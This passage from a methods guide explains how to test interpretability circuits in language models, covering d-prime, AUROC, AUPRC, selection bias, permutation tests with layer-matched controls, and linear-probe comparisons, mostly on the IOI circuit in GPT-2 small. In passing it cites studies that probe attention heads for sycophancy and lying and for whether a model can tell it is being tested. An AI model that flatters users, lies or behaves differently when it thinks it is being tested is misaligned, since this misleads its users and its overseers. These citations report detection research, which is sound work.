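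AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the effects. The researcher compares every circuit head with every complement head (26 × 118 = 3,068 pairs) and calculates the share of pairs in which the circuit head has the larger effect, counting ties as half. The head with an effect of 1.0 was almost certainly above every complement head already, so raising its effect to 4.0 does not change the AUROC. AUROC also requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The researcher can convert it to the d′ scale with √2 × z(AUROC) to compare it with published values, though an AUROC of exactly 1 converts to infinity.

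AUROC depends only on the ranks of the effects, not their sizes. If every circuit head had an effect of 0.002 and every other head 0.001, AUROC would be 1, although none of the heads would matter. D-prime doesn't solve this, since dividing all the effects by 100 leaves it unchanged. Only the mean effects, in units of the task score, show whether the difference is large enough to matter. None of these statistics can correct for how the circuit was chosen. If a researcher picked the heads for their large effects, d-prime will be high for that reason alone.

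The choice between signed and absolute effects also matters for AUROC. If the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Mover Heads rank last of all 144 heads by signed effect, they score below the complement head in every pairwise comparison, so AUROC can't exceed 24/26, or 0.92, even if the other 24 circuit heads score above every complement head.

### Precision when the circuit is small

AUROC can also be high despite many false alarms if the circuit is a small part of the network. Precision, the share of flagged heads that belong to the circuit, shows how common these false alarms are. In the worked example, precision is about 72% (21 of 29 heads) at a cut-off of 0.15 but only about 33% (23 of 70) at 0.05.

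The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (the hit rate) as the cut-off falls. Chance for AUROC is always 0.5, but chance for AUPRC is the circuit's share of all heads, because a random ranking contains circuit heads in that proportion, on average, at every cut-off. For the IOI circuit this is 26/144, or 0.18. The AUPRC in the worked example is about 0.85, assuming the effects are normally distributed.

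Two invented rankings of 144 heads show what AUPRC adds. The circuit has 12 heads in both.

| Order of the heads, from largest effect | AUROC | AUPRC | Circuit heads in the top 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 other heads, then all 12 circuit heads | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 10 circuit heads, then 78 other heads, then the last 2 circuit heads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 10 |

AUROC alone does not distinguish these two rows. In the top row, the thirteen most important heads in the network are all outside the circuit, which nearly refutes the claim. In the bottom row, the claim holds for ten heads and looks wrong for two.

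Mechanistic Validity states that for a circuit of 12 heads in a model with 144, AUROC can reach 0.9 while precision is below 0.1, so that nearly every head the method flags is a mistake. This is possible, but one should expect higher precision. If the effects in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. A cut-off halfway between the two means then flags 82% of the circuit, about 10 heads, and 18% of the other heads, about 24. Precision is therefore 0.29, which is poor but more than three times the chance level of 0.083.

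Under these assumptions, precision would fall below 0.1 only if the cut-off were low enough to flag about 120 of the 144 heads, which nobody would choose. With other distributions, precision can be that low even at a strict cut-off. In the top row of the table, only one of the 14 highest-ranked heads is in the circuit, a precision of 0.07, but flagging 25 heads in the same ranking raises precision to 0.48. The framework is right that AUROC should be reported with AUPRC, but its example exaggerates the reason.

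Its warning applies more to edges than to heads, because a circuit usually contains a much smaller share of a network's edges than of its heads. The IOI circuit has 1,041 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, or about 3%. At that share, and under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.87 gives a precision of about 0.11 when the threshold is halfway between the two means.

### Pass marks

Mechanistic Validity classifies a d′ above 1 as moderate and one above 2 as strong. The thresholds differ elsewhere on the site. *Criterion M4* requires a d′ of at least 2.0, an AUROC of at least 0.85 and an AUPRC above chance. *Measurement Validity* sets the thresholds at 1.5 for d′, 0.80 for AUROC and 0.50 for AUPRC.

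These thresholds are conventions, and they are not very consistent with each other. Under normality, a d′ of 2.0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, so the d′ threshold in *Criterion M4* is much stricter than its AUROC threshold. A d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86, roughly as *Measurement Validity* says, but its own AUROC threshold of 0.80 requires a d′ of only 1.2. The AUPRC thresholds conflict directly, since *Criterion M4* describes 0.40 as excellent for a circuit of five heads, where chance is 0.035, and *Measurement Validity* would fail the same result.

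The framework doesn't derive any of the pass marks from data on circuits that later turned out to be right or wrong. It also defines d′ in terms of hit and false-alarm rates without fixing a cut-off. The invented circuit, whose AUROC is 0.88, passes a mark of 2 at a cut-off of 0.15 but fails at 0.05. It also passes with Cohen's *d* but fails with the averaged variance. A researcher who wants to use a pass mark should state both the mark and the formula before looking at the effects.

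The site's advice to report AUPRC for circuits with fewer than 25 components has a similar weakness, because precision depends on the circuit's share of the network, not its absolute size. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so the rule narrowly excludes it. The rule would also exclude a 26-head circuit in a model with 1,024 heads, even though chance precision there is under 3%. AUPRC requires no extra experiments, so there is little reason to leave it out.

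### ROC curves in circuit discovery

Circuit researchers first used AUROC to grade automatic methods for finding circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works backwards, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the replacement changes the model's output by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Higher thresholds leave smaller circuits, so running the algorithm at many thresholds traces out a curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. Hits and false alarms were judged against circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

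"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. One ranks components by a gradient-based importance score. The other, Subnetwork Probing, learns which components to keep, and despite its name, this version trains no probe. The AUROCs below measure how well each method recovers the components of the IOI circuit when its objective is to match the full model's output.

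| Method | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.880 | 0.458 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.842 | 0.605 |
| Importance score | 0.668 | 0.671 |

Changing what replaces the removed signal took ACDC from the best of the three methods to slightly worse than chance. With corrupted activations, switching the optimized score to the logit difference also lowered ACDC's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.777. The runs that used the logit difference failed to recover the Negative Name Mover Heads, which methods optimizing that score tend to discard because removing them improves it.

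Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits they used as correct answers probably include unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* objects that this kind of grading treated published circuits as ground truth without accounting for how much the circuits' recovery figures depend on experimental details. *Mechanistic Validity* notes that if similar interventions produced both the reference circuit and the new ranking, some of the agreement between them follows automatically from the similar methods.

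The two-part test uses AUROC to judge the circuit, assuming the measured effects are correct, whereas circuit discovery uses it to judge the method, assuming the circuit is correct. A low AUROC can't show whether the method or the circuit is at fault. Conmy and colleagues took ACDC's 0.458 as evidence that the method is sensitive to its settings. Someone who was testing the IOI circuit instead of the algorithm, and had run only the version with zeros, could have taken the same number as evidence that the circuit's components are no more important than the rest.

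## Checking that the causal difference does not come from how the circuit was chosen

Researchers often include a head in a circuit because intervening on it had a large effect on the task. If they then compare the circuit with its complement on the same measurements, the circuit's heads will have larger effects because the researchers picked them for having large effects. This selection bias can produce a high d-prime even when no head matters to the task.

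### A high d-prime from noise

Suppose that none of 144 heads has any effect on the task, so the measured effects are pure error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher picks the 26 heads with the largest measured effects and calls them a circuit. They make up 18.06% of the heads, and the cut-off *t* that leaves this share of a normal distribution above it is 0.913, where the normal curve has a height of 0.263. The mean of the values above the cut-off is this height divided by the share above. The mean of the values below is minus the height divided by the share below:

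μ₁ = 0.263 / 0.1806 = 1.46,

μ₂ = −0.263 / 0.8194 = −0.32.

The variance of each group is 1 + *t*μ − μ², which gives 0.21 for the circuit and 0.60 for the complement. With the averaged variance in the denominator,

d′ = (1.46 + 0.32) / √((0.21 + 0.60) / 2) ≈ 2.8.

AUROC is 1 because every head in the "circuit" ranks above every head outside it. If the researcher measures the same heads on new prompts, the errors are new as well, so d-prime is zero on average and usually falls between −0.4 and 0.4.

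Results from real experiments can also disappear on test data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) measured how much a small language model depends on its internal representation of a cue in the prompt. On the data used for selection, the effect was 0.0018, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test data it was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

### Separate prompts for discovery and testing

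The remedy is to find the circuit on one set of prompts and measure d-prime on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used 1,000 prompts per task to find circuits and 200 others to test them. For IOI, the two sets should use different templates as well as different names. Someone testing a published circuit can generate new prompts.

Using held-out prompts removes the advantage that selected heads get from chance, but the comparison is still partly circular. In the noise example, the first and second measurements of a head are uncorrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, the same selection would give a d-prime of about 1.0 on new prompts, and if it were 0.97, about 2.6. Precise measurements therefore guarantee a high d-prime for the top 26 of any 144 heads, even if the effects form a smooth continuum with no separate group at the top. In that case, a high held-out d-prime shows that the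 heads differ in their effects, but not that the circuit is a natural unit.

The comparison means more if the researcher chose the circuit on evidence other than its causal effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* picks heads by how much attention they pay to the positions that matter for the task before ablating them. Heads chosen by their attention can still fail the test. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads in a model of gene activity by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Ablating 20 random heads did more damage than ablating the top-ranked ones.

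### Matched control sets and the permutation test

Even on held-out prompts, a researcher needs to know what value of the statistic an ordinary set of heads would give. The procedure is:

1. Compute the statistic for the circuit on the test prompts. It could be the mean effect of the circuit's heads, or d-prime.
2. Draw a control set at random, with the same number of heads from each layer as the circuit.
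3. Compute the same statistic for the control set.
4. Repeat the draw *B* times, and count the number of draws *b* that score at least as high as the circuit.

The p-value is then (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1). Adding 1 counts the circuit itself as one of the possible sets and prevents a p-value of zero. If the statistic uses only single-head effects, the draws can reuse the 144 effects already measured, with no new model runs. Ablating each set as a group requires new runs but also captures interactions between heads.

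The control sets can be drawn from all the heads or only from the complement. The circuit passes the test more easily if they come from the complement, because no control set can then contain any of the circuit's strong heads. Using only the complement can also leave too few heads to choose from. Six of the 12 heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small belong to the IOI circuit, so every matched set from the complement has to include the other six.

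A strict permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels "circuit" and "complement" among the heads of each layer. If being in the circuit made no difference within a layer, every shuffle would be equally likely, which justifies the p-value. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shuffled head labels within layers 10,000 times to test whether the heads most important for flattering users overlap with those most important for lying. The overlap was larger than chance in all eight models. Shuffling is the better choice for the IOI circuit, with d-prime recomputed after each shuffle for the 26 heads now labeled "circuit".

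Kadir and Sonntag (2026) showed in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that a single control set is not enough. In a model that answers questions about images, they used 12 versions of an attention score to pick 12 sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. They then forced each set to attend to a chosen region and measured how much more probable the right answer was when that region was the relevant one. The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its controls. Two earlier studies had each used a single random set, which could have made almost any set of heads look good or bad.

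The same heads gave a much clearer result when Kadir and Sonntag stopped them from attending to the image at all. Doing this to two of the 12 sets reduced the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while doing it to random sets had almost no effect. The two reductions were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets.

They needed 250 draws because they were testing 12 sets at once. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 draws, and 1/251, or 0.004, with 250. Correcting for 12 tests multiplies these by 12, giving 0.57 and 0.048, so with 20 draws no set could have passed, however large its effect.

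### Matching layers and other properties

Layers differ in how much they contribute to the final logits, so a set of heads can look important only because of which layers it is in. This is a particular risk with early layers, because everything after them depends on their output. A circuit with many early heads would have a larger causal effect than control sets drawn from the whole network, even if any other heads from the same layers would have had as large an effect.

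Poor matching can also hide a real effect. In one of the models in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), 65 controls did at least as much damage as the heads under test. The most damaging controls were heads in layer 1, and excluding that layer from the comparison reduced the number from 65 to 0.

Heads matched on layer can still differ in other ways. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studied a head in layer 26 of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Ablating it did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating a control with similar activation size, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating a control with similarly large output weights. A head with large output weights changes the residual stream more regardless of its function, so much of this head's apparent importance may come from the size of its weights. But a head may have large weights because training made it important to the task, and matching on them would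 then remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Layer matching should therefore be standard, with weight matching as an additional check. A layer with twelve heads also has too few to match closely on several properties at once.

### Matched controls in GPT-2 small

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* combines held-out prompts with random and layer-matched controls. Each prompt gave GPT-2 small four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to produce the fourth. The study measured the effect of zeroing each head on 100 prompts, selected the five heads with the largest effects, and tested them on another 100 prompts.

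Effects are in nats, the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms. On the held-out prompts, the five heads' mean effect was 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). An effect of that size cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

| Heads | Mean effect (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| 1,000 random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
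| 1,000 layer-matched sets of five | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set of either kind reached 0.412, so both p-values are 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Each layer-matched set had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, as the selected set does, with no repeats and none of the selected heads. Matching raised the average control effect from 0.029 to 0.051, which is small next to 0.412.

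These p-values are only weak evidence that the five heads are specific to copying. The study had picked the heads with the largest effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so random sets had hardly any chance of beating the five on the second half. The result confirms that the effects replicate, but it would have been much the same whether or not the five heads had anything to do with copying in particular.

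### Task specificity

To test whether the effects were specific to copying, the study also measured them on arithmetic problems. Subtracting the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying left 0.139 nats for the selected heads. Ablating them therefore impaired arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as it impaired copying. The mean difference for random sets was 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that 7.8% of them would be expected to have a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the selected heads' difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

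In the smaller model, DistilGPT2, the five selected heads had a difference of 0.492 nats, against 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001). The evidence for specificity is therefore good in DistilGPT2 but weak in the larger model. Arithmetic was also a poor comparison task, because neither model could do it.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* made a broader comparison, with six tasks and five models. For each task, it ablated the task's own circuit and the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared how much accuracy fell. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others. With a second method for finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Yet for most tasks, ablating these circuits lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP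 layers, so their components mattered to the model, but mostly for all the tasks rather than for one in particular.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

The result for heads and MLP layers may understate how task-specific circuits containing only heads are, since most of the shared components in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP layers. But excluding the shared components generally didn't leave a set that was specific to its task. For each pair of tasks, the study ablated the components that belonged to only one of the two circuits. Ablating those from the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, including IOI, the ablation either harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's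 own task or had little effect on any task.

A circuit can also have a larger effect than random components, and replicate that effect on new prompts, without carrying information about the particular question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model to choose the capital of a country from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the logit difference between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 reduced it by 24%. But resample ablation, which replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model's answer depended on this nearly constant signal, which contained no detectable information about which capital was right.

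To check specificity in the two-part test, the researcher needs a second set of 144 effects, measured on another task that the model can do. Dividing each effect by the model's ordinary score on the same task puts the two sets on a similar scale. The researcher can then subtract one set from the other and run the permutation test on the differences. If the second task is unrelated to the first, passing can only rule out general damage to the model. A closely related task makes the test stricter, but the two tasks may use the same heads, so a small difference would not necessarily count against the circuit.

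### Tests of six published circuits

Comparisons with random circuits predate all these studies. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The other four were for IOI, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting a year later than a given one (greater-than), and filling in variable names in Python documentation (docstring).

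The compiled circuits met all three conditions for an ideal circuit. The induction circuit met two but did not match the model's performance. The docstring circuit met only one, having no unnecessary edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits met none. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's could be removed without much change in how closely each circuit matched the model.

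All four did well against random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because nearly every random circuit is missing something the task needs, and one missing edge may be enough to seriously harm performance. If each edge has a 90% chance of inclusion, the chance that a random circuit contains all 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit is about 1 in 10⁴⁸.

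The study also compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. When the random circuits came from the complement, removing any of the four published circuits did significantly more damage. When they came from the whole model, and so could share edges with the circuit, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage. The two-part test concerns the difference between circuit and complement, so either source is reasonable, but researchers should report which one they used along with the p-value.

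With resample ablation, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the IOI or greater-than circuit alone, which casts doubt on removal as a measure of circuit quality. The result fits the earlier finding that the heads outside the IOI circuit push toward the wrong name once the circuit is gone. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation.

### Beating random sets and being unique

A circuit can outperform every random set a researcher draws and still be one of many that do the task equally well. If 10²⁰ of the 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads worked as well as the published IOI circuit, they would make up one in 300 million sets, and 1,000 random draws would almost certainly include none of them. The permutation test therefore provides very little evidence that a circuit is unique, and a researcher who wants to find alternatives has to search for them rather than rely on random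 draws.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a search that penalized reusing edges from an earlier circuit. The search produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches without the penalty, the circuits had 987 edges on average but only 20 in common.

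These results show that many small subgraphs can do the task in isolation, but it is less clear whether the intact model uses them all. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Evidently, either the second circuit needs the few edges it shares with the first to do the task inside the rest of the network, or other edges interfere with it.

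Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges that reached 86.7% accuracy. Its only attention head is L10H7, a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the score of the correct name in the full model. Perhaps the circuit succeeds in isolation because this head lowers the score of the repeated name even more. If so, the three edges solve the task in a way that the full model doesn't rely on.

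Searches rarely settle on one set of edges, but studies differ on how much the resulting circuits have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed between common and rare words, and also between repeated searches with the same kind of words. But the edges shared by circuits for most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. This suggests that the circuits share a core set of edges and that their other edges are interchangeable.

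In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much less agreement for IOI in GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices in the search, such as the ablation method and the score, using only options from published work. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, the typical pair shared 4% of their edges. The mean was 14%, about 45 times the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the median size. The most common conclusion was that the model does the task mainly in the early layers, and the second most common was that it does the task in the late layers.

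Circuit size explains some of this disagreement. About a third of these circuits had 10 edges, while others had thousands. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 500-edge one, the two share only 2% of their combined edges, even though they don't conflict. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs led to different conclusions about which layers perform the computation.

Some circuits seem hard to replace. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living things from objects. In GPT-2, it removed 20 important connections from a circuit that recovered 86% of the model's performance, then searched again. The best replacement recovered 2%. The original circuit also outperformed random circuits of the same size by 88 percentage points. Together, these results are much better evidence that the circuit is unique than the comparison with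 random circuits alone, though a different search method might still find a substitute.

The number of alternative circuits may also depend on how strongly the model prefers the right answer. For each of a series of two-step questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, inserting activations from the first step to see whether the model would give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Inserting activations into all 12 neurons had this effect in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

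The same question arises for Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) used two methods to select heads that respond strongly to the marker at the start of a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, each method chose 254 heads, and only 13 were in both sets. Ablating the first set raised the loss on the next few tokens by 1.70 nats more than ablating random sets of the same size, and ablating the second raised it by 2.40.

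To check whether the 13 shared heads were responsible, they ablated the rest of each set separately. The remaining heads in the first set still had an effect of 0.82 nats, but those in the second had none they could distinguish from zero (−0.16), so the second set's effect came almost entirely from the shared heads. They repeated the comparison with a smaller model and with a second measure, the loss when predicting line breaks. In all four combinations of model and measure, the remaining heads in at least one set had a clear effect. Those in both sets had a clear effect only on predicting line breaks in the larger model (6.58 and 1.68 nats).

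Large effects from removing either set show that the first selection method missed heads that matter. They don't establish two independent circuits. If either set could perform the task alone, removing one should have little effect while the other is intact. Large effects from both are just as consistent with a single mechanism that needs heads from each.

In the two-part test, missed heads count as part of the complement. They raise the complement's mean effect and its spread, which lowers d-prime even if every head in the circuit belongs in it. Before attributing a low d-prime to the circuit, a researcher can select heads by a second method and ablate the heads that only one of the methods chose. Jiang and Zhang recommend this check, which takes two more ablations.

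## Comparing how well a linear probe reads the circuit and the complement

The second half of the two-part test compares the accuracy of linear probes on the circuit and on a matched control set from the complement, using held-out prompts:

subnetwork probe advantage = accuracy on the circuit − accuracy on the control set.

If probes average 86% accuracy on the circuit's heads and 81% on the control heads, the circuit's advantage is 5 percentage points. Whether that difference is real depends on how the researcher trained the probes and how many heads each average covers.

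### One probe per head or one per set

One design trains a separate probe on each head and averages the accuracies within each set. With *k* heads in each set and *a*ᵢ for the accuracy of the probe on head *i*,

advantage = (sum of *a*ᵢ over the circuit) / *k* − (sum of *a*ᵢ over the control set) / *k*.

The other design concatenates the outputs of all the heads in a set into one vector and trains a single probe on that vector.

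The joined probe measures how well the label can be read from the whole set of heads, while the per-head average measures how well it can be read from a typical head. The two results can differ widely. Suppose that one head outputs a number *u*, another outputs an independent number *v*, both are normally distributed around zero with equal variance, and the label is whether *u* + *v* is positive. A probe on either head alone gets 75% right, but a probe on both gets 100%. If one head in a circuit of 26 predicts a balanced two-valued label perfectly and the other 25 carry no information about it, the joined probe gets 100%, but the per-head average is only 52%.

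The joined design needs sets of equal size. Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers per token, which a fixed matrix turns into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. Probes on heads usually take the 64 numbers as input, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit give the probe 1,664 inputs, while the 118 heads outside it give 7,552. A linear probe with *d* inputs can fit almost any assignment of two labels to *d* + 1 prompts. With 5,000 training prompts, the probe on the whole complement could therefore fit random labels perfectly, while the probe on the circuit could not. On held-out prompts, the extra inputs might raise accuracy because they carry more information, or lower it because the probe overfits. Either way, we would learn little about the circuit from the difference in accuracy.

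A larger set of heads also makes it easier to reconstruct a head outside the set. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted one head's keys, queries and values (the vectors from which it computes its attention and output) as weighted sums of other heads' vectors. In all three models it tested, the predictions improved steadily as it added heads. If head outputs behave the same way, a linear probe on 118 heads could partly reconstruct the information a circuit head carries, and even a probe on a control set of 26 heads could reconstruct some of it.

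Separate probes avoid the size problem because each has 64 inputs, whichever group its head belongs to. They also give one accuracy per head, just as the first half of the test gives one causal effect per head. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measured probe accuracy for every head in this way to look for signs that a model is flattering its user. These advantages make separate probes the better default, with the joined probe as a supplement for information spread across several heads.

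### The label and the token position

The label can be the model's output or an intermediate variable that the circuit supposedly computes. For IOI, the output is a name, and the model almost always picks the right one, so it hardly matters whether the label is the model's answer or the correct answer. On a harder task the two differ more often, and a probe for the model's answer is the fairer test of a circuit that supposedly produces it.

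An intermediate variable suits some heads in a circuit and not others. For example, the label used earlier records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A head that signals the position of the repetition could score well on this label. A Name Mover Head that outputs a copy of "Mary" might score at chance, because "Mary" comes first in half of the prompts and second in the other half. Averaging the two scores would give a mediocre result even though both heads perform their roles in the circuit. A better approach is to choose a label for each group of heads from the published account of the circuit, and to use the same label for that group's matched control heads.

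*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that does its intermediate reasoning in its activations instead of in written text. It trained linear probes to predict the intermediate result and the last input number on a chained arithmetic task. It then mapped the accuracy for each target by token position and depth, using only runs in which the model's final answer was right.

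A label is too easy to be useful if a single word in the prompt reveals it, because nearly every head that attends to the word will score close to 100%, leaving no room for the circuit to outperform the complement. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) trained probes to tell whether a scenario concerned the short or the long term, and peak accuracy was between 98.8% and 99.5% in all seven models. In the 26-layer Gemma2-2B, accuracy peaked at layer 1 when a phrase such as "next year" gave the answer away, and more than a third of the way through the layers when the model had to infer the time scale from the activity. IOI is a better case because the answer depends on a relation between words.

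A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how it uses token positions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe averaged 31.85% accuracy, and did slightly better than chance only in the later layers and near the end of the text. A probe that also learned how much weight to give each position reached 87.98%. The same kind of probe got 28.24% when trained on random labels, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

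For IOI, the natural choice is to probe each circuit head at the position where it is thought to act, such as the second "John" for Duplicate Token Heads and the end of the prompt for Name Mover Heads. A control head has no such position, but it can be probed at the position of the circuit head it is matched with. This keeps the position the same within each pair but may miss information that the control head holds at other positions. Probing both groups at several positions and reporting all the results would show whether this happens.

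### Training the probes

The probes for the circuit and the complement need the same training procedure. The most common safeguard against overfitting is an L2 penalty, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. The penalty is larger for heads with small outputs, because their weights must be larger to have the same influence. The researcher should therefore standardize each input before training the probes, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training prompts.

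Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) set a good example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, inserted each into a run where the model had to answer at once, and labeled it by whether the model then answered correctly. Their linear probes used standardized inputs, an L2 penalty and balanced training sets. Because activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, they split the data by question, so no probe was tested on a chain it had been trained on. They reported AUROC instead of accuracy because most insertions failed (83% in one of the two models). A probe that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate in that model, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. Their probes had average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 in the two models.

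The equivalent for IOI is to keep whole templates and whole sets of names out of the training prompts. The test prompts should also exclude any that were used to find the circuit.

The researcher needs a third group of prompts for choosing the penalty and any other setting that varies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, picking the best layer on the test data raised the reported peak accuracy by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer was picked this way. If the researcher tuned the circuit's probes on the test data but not the control set's, an inflation of 0.034 would account for most of an advantage of 0.05.

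Probe comparisons, like interventions, need controls from the same layers as the circuit, because decodability changes with depth. In the map of heads described above, the sycophancy signals were concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers, so almost any circuit from those layers would have given higher probe accuracy than controls drawn from the whole network.

Prompt wording may matter more than any of this. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes that are supposed to measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested. He built the probes from 36 combinations of prompt wording, with the task text unchanged, and correlated their scores with model size across four models of one family. Three of these combinations gave correlations of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.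 When he also varied details that published descriptions leave out, such as which tokens to drop before averaging, those details became the largest single source of variance, at 27.5%.

Noël builds his probes from the difference between two average activations and compares whole models, so his percentages don't apply to heads. The two-part test uses the same prompts for the circuit and the control set, which cancels any effect that wording has on both. A particular wording could still make the circuit's heads easier to decode, so the circuit's advantage needs to appear across several templates.

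### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can be accurate because it has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that it kept in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is then

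selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first two rows strongly support using linear probes. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 21 on the control task, so the small gain on the real task may well come from the probe's greater capacity. Regularization could reduce memorization with little loss of accuracy. For instance, restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered accuracy only to 97.0. Dropout, which randomly blanks out inputs during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help probes with hidden layers.

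The third row bears directly on the subnetwork probe advantage. By accuracy, the first layer of ELMo is slightly better for parts of speech, and by selectivity the second layer is clearly better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe on both tasks. A comparison between a circuit and a control set can reverse in the same way, so it is worth computing the difference in selectivity too:

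The difference in how well a linear probe reads the circuit and the control set can be measured as (real accuracy on the circuit − real accuracy on the control set) − (control-task accuracy on the circuit − control-task accuracy on the control set).

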